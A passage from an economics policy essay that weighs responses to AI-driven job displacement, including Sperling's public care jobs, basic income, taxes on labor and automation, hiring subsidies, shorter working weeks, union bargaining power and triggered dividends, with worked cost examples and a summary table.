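Sperling supports the third by comparing costs in an earlier essay, *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*. Basic income plans cost $3 trillion a year or more. He calculates that for about $1 trillion less, the government could fund 20 million jobs at $75,000 each ($1.5 trillion in total), a $10,000 allowance for working families with young children, $10,000 wage bonuses, and wage insurance or training for 50 million people. The comparison exaggerates the advantage, because the government would tax back much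 of a basic income from people who didn't need it.

His fourth objection rests on shortages that already exist. Between 8 and 16 million Americans have disabilities such as autism or cerebral palsy, but there are only about 1.5 million skilled workers to support them. About 40% of those workers leave within a year, often for better-paid work in ordinary service businesses. Eight million students attend schools without a counselor. Sperling would create jobs partly by guaranteeing home care through Medicare or Medicaid, the public health insurance programs, and partly through grants to states and cities. States would have to keep up their own spending so they couldn't use the grants to pay for jobs they already funded.

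Twenty million is almost three times the number of Americans now unemployed. Today, a program that size would have to hire most of its workers away from other employers, which would push up wages and prices. It makes sense only if displacement is very large, but a smaller program could fill some of the shortages now. Public jobs would help if spending were weak or if private employers had little use for people. They would help with mismatch only if the unemployed could and would do them.

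Sperling accepts that many displaced workers won't become carers. He cites research by David Autor and others showing that areas hurt by Chinese imports eventually regained employment through jobs in health, education and other services. Those jobs went more often to people new to the job market than to former factory workers, so care jobs are more likely to benefit people starting work than those who have been displaced.

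The record of public job programs is mixed. In the 1930s, the Civilian Conservation Corps put young men to work in parks and forests. Those who joined lived longer and earned 4.6% more over their lives, according to research that Sperling cites. But Card, Kluve and Weber (2018), in *What Works?*, reviewed more than 200 studies of employment programs and found that public jobs did little to help people get ordinary jobs later. That is a serious weakness if unemployment is temporary, but it matters less if ordinary jobs have become scarce.

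### The case for cash

The strongest reply to Sperling is that a public job makes sense only while human work is worth close to what it costs. Suppose Maya has a care job that costs the government $75,000 a year. If a machine could provide equally good care for $10,000, the government could pay for the machine and give Maya the other $65,000. The total cost would be the same, the patient would still get care, and Maya would be free to do what she liked. The job would be worth keeping only if she or the patient valued having a person do it, though Sperling expects that many patients would.

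The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* adds that governments now limit benefits partly to avoid discouraging work. That reason weakens as labor becomes less valuable, and higher productivity makes benefits easier to afford. Cash also reaches people whom a jobs program would miss. Santens, in *Universal Basic Income (UBI) Is Your Productivity Dividend*, points out that no union contract or minimum wage pays a parent who stays home with a child. Sperling partly agrees and would consider tax relief or pay for some people who look after relatives. But the government would have to decide whose care qualified.

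In a Blue Rose Research poll, 54% of voters wanted the government to respond to AI unemployment by creating good jobs, and 17% preferred direct income support. Sperling has the better argument as long as people do care work much better than machines. If that changes, an expensive jobs program could become a basic income that people have to show up to work to receive.

### Taxes on automation and subsidies for hiring

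Governments can also change the cost of employing people. Sperling cites an estimate by Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo that the United States taxes labor at about 26% and software and equipment at about 5%. Suppose a clerk would work for $3,000 a month and software costs $3,400. After those taxes, the clerk costs $3,780 and the software $3,570, so the firm buys the software even though it costs more before tax. Taxing both at the same rate would save the clerk's job, but no plausible tax would save it if the software cost $400.

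Taxing labor and capital more evenly discourages only automation that saves little. It also prevents revenue from falling as income shifts away from wages. A special tax on automation goes further. The argument for it in economic models is that a firm that lays people off ignores the sales other firms lose as a result. Such a tax is hard to apply because the same software can help one clerk do the work of three and replace the other two, which makes it unclear what counts as automation.

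The Economic Policy Institute has suggested slowing the adoption of AI with a "token tax" on its use, based on the units of text a model processes. Token use would be easier to measure, but the tax would also fall on a doctor who used AI to write up notes. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) recommends encouraging technology that makes human skills more valuable. Sperling gives the example of IKEA, which handed routine calls to AI and retrained many call-center staff as interior design advisers.

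Subsidizing employers is more direct. Between 2007 and 2009, Sweden roughly halved employers' payroll tax for young workers. *Payroll Taxes, Firm Behavior, and Rent Sharing* (Saez, Schoefer and Seim, 2019) found that the youth employment rate rose 2 to 3 percentage points relative to that of slightly older people. A similar cut might help Maya, whether firms were short of customers or preferred AI to beginners, but it would be expensive. If a city's firms already employ 100 young workers and a $5,000 subsidy for each leads them to hire five more, the government pays $525,000, or $105,000 per additional job. Limiting the subsidy to firms that expand their staff would cost less.

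Wage subsidies also get more expensive as machines get cheaper. If software does clerical work for $6 an hour and a clerk needs $15, a subsidy of $9 an hour, or $18,000 a year for full-time work, would make the clerk competitive. If the software's price falls to $1, the subsidy has to rise to $28,000 a year, and at some point it would be simpler to give the clerk the money directly.

### Shorter hours

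A shorter working week could spread a limited amount of work among more people. Sperling describes a firm that needs 4,000 hours of work a week and could employ either 100 people for 40 hours or 125 people for 32. But if it spends $10,000 a year on each employee's health insurance, the extra 25 people cost it $250,000 a year. He would subsidize the insurance or stop tying it to employment. The Center for American Progress (2024), a progressive research group, also wants to restore overtime pay. In 1975, the pay threshold guaranteed overtime pay to 63% of full-time salaried workers, compared with fewer than 15% today. Without overtime pay, a firm can get extra hours from its existing staff without paying them more, instead of hiring somebody.

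Pay is the harder problem, because if people work 32 hours instead of 40 for the same weekly wage, each hour costs the employer 25% more. France shortened its standard week from 40 hours to 39 in 1982, and monthly pay mostly stayed the same. Crépon and Kramarz (2002), in *Employed 40 Hours or Not Employed 39*, found that people who had worked 40 hours became more likely to lose their jobs than those whose hours were already shorter.

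Recent trials of a four-day week have mostly pleased the employees and companies that volunteered for them. But these companies aimed to get the same work done in less time, and a firm that succeeds has no reason to hire more people. The trials are evidence that people can share productivity gains as free time, but they are weak evidence on whether shorter hours reduce unemployment.

Temporary work-sharing has a better record in recessions. In 2009 the German government replaced part of workers' lost pay when firms cut hours instead of staff, and unemployment barely rose even though output fell sharply. Work-sharing suits Ruth, whose employer expects its customers to return, but it would only delay Neil's layoff.

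### Bargaining power and the ordinary welfare state

The Economic Policy Institute's *The pressing threat to workers isn’t AI, it’s unbalanced employer power* attributes slow wage growth to weak unions, an eroded minimum wage and changed priorities in macroeconomic policy. Baker (2026) makes the same case in *Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom*, using evidence from 1947 to 1973. Productivity grew by about 3% a year in that period, roughly a third of private-sector workers were in unions in the 1950s, and most people's living standards rose quickly.

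Suppose a clerk's work is worth $30 an hour to a firm that pays $22, because clerks have few other employers to choose from. A union could raise the wage to $27 and the firm would still want to employ the clerk. If software does the same work for $6, the union can bargain over severance pay or retraining, but it can't make the clerk worth $27 to the firm. Stronger bargaining counters employers' power over wages, and it raises total spending if workers spend more of the money than owners would. It doesn't fix mismatches between workers and jobs, and it becomes less effective as employers need fewer people. The Economic Policy Institute's own economists accept this limit. Asked in their May webinar what should happen if AI did devalue labor, they said, "Ownership has to be redistributed."

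In *AI could destroy the labor market*, the left-wing policy analyst Matt Bruenig (2026) argues that ordinary social democratic policy would work perfectly well for every version of the problem. Americans already move from employment to joblessness more than 60 million times a year, and most of the population, including children and retired people, has no job at any given time. Generous unemployment benefits, child allowances, health care and education would support people whatever effect AI had, and public ownership and corporate taxes could limit the concentration of wealth.

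Bruenig also doubts that a few AI companies will capture a huge share of national income, because customers can easily switch between hundreds of models, many free to download. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best downloadable model about three months behind the best closed ones in December. But competition between AI companies doesn't protect wages. It could make the software that replaces Neil cheaper, and the savings could go to his employer's shareholders.

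Bruenig is largely right about how to support people without work, but a country would have to change how it funds that support. Suppose a government takes 26% of wages and 5% of other income. If wages make up $60 of every $100 of income, it collects $17.60 of that $100. If wages fall to $40, it collects $13.40, and total income would have to grow by 31% to restore the lost revenue. These policies also don't increase employers' demand for workers, so they wouldn't satisfy anyone who agrees with Sperling about work.

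### What to adopt before the outcome is clear

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts policies into four groups. "Brakes" slow automation, such as an Illinois law that bars colleges from replacing community college teachers with AI. "Steers" encourage employers and workers to make less vulnerable choices, such as through government purchasing or training for skilled trades. "Buffers", such as unemployment insurance, reduce the harm to people who lose work. "Shifts" change the role of paid work or the ownership of wealth, and include public funds and shorter work weeks.

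The Brookings framework is useful because it shows that a retraining program and a wealth fund solve different problems. But Brookings recommends some of everything, which does little to help a government with limited money choose. Restrictions on automation can also do harm where workers are scarce. For example, a law that reserves therapy for human therapists protects their jobs but could leave some patients without help.

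Noahpinion's *Democratic economic policy in the age of AI* recommends policies that would make sense whatever AI does to jobs. By that standard, some of the measures in this section are worth adopting now, and others only if displacement becomes severe.

| Measure | If automation causes little unemployment | If it causes much |
|---|---|---|
| More even taxes on labor and software | Worth adopting | Still useful, but saves fewer jobs as machines get cheaper |
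| Stronger bargaining rights | Worth adopting where employers hold down pay | Less effective as employers need fewer people |
| Public jobs in care and schools | Worth adopting where there are shortages | Worth expanding while people do the work well |
| Hiring subsidies | Worth trying for new entrants | Useful until cash becomes cheaper |
| A broad public investment fund | Worth starting small | Valuable if it has had time to grow |
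| A shorter legal working week | Better left to workers and employers | Worth adopting if hourly productivity has risen enough |
| Special taxes or limits on automation | Probably a mistake | Useful for gaining time |
| A large basic income | Too expensive as an unemployment policy | Necessary if most people can't earn a living |

Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) acknowledges that retraining and job matching might not restore full employment if AI could replace human labor across most of the economy, and that governments would then have to consider how fast to let AI spread. Congress could prepare for that situation without spending money on it yet. Sperling raises the possibility of a trigger that would shorten the standard workweek to 32 hours after several years of unprecedented productivity growth.

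A dividend could work in a similar way. Suppose Congress taxed capital income and, whenever labor's share of national income fell below 50%, divided the shortfall equally among all adults. At the recent figure of 49.6%, each adult would get about $470 a year. If labor's share fell to 40%, the payment would be about $11,700 a year, or nearly $1,000 a month. But a burst of inflation can also reduce labor's share, so the government could send out larger checks while prices were already rising quickly. Basing the payment on a five-year average would reduce that risk but delay help if automation moved quickly.
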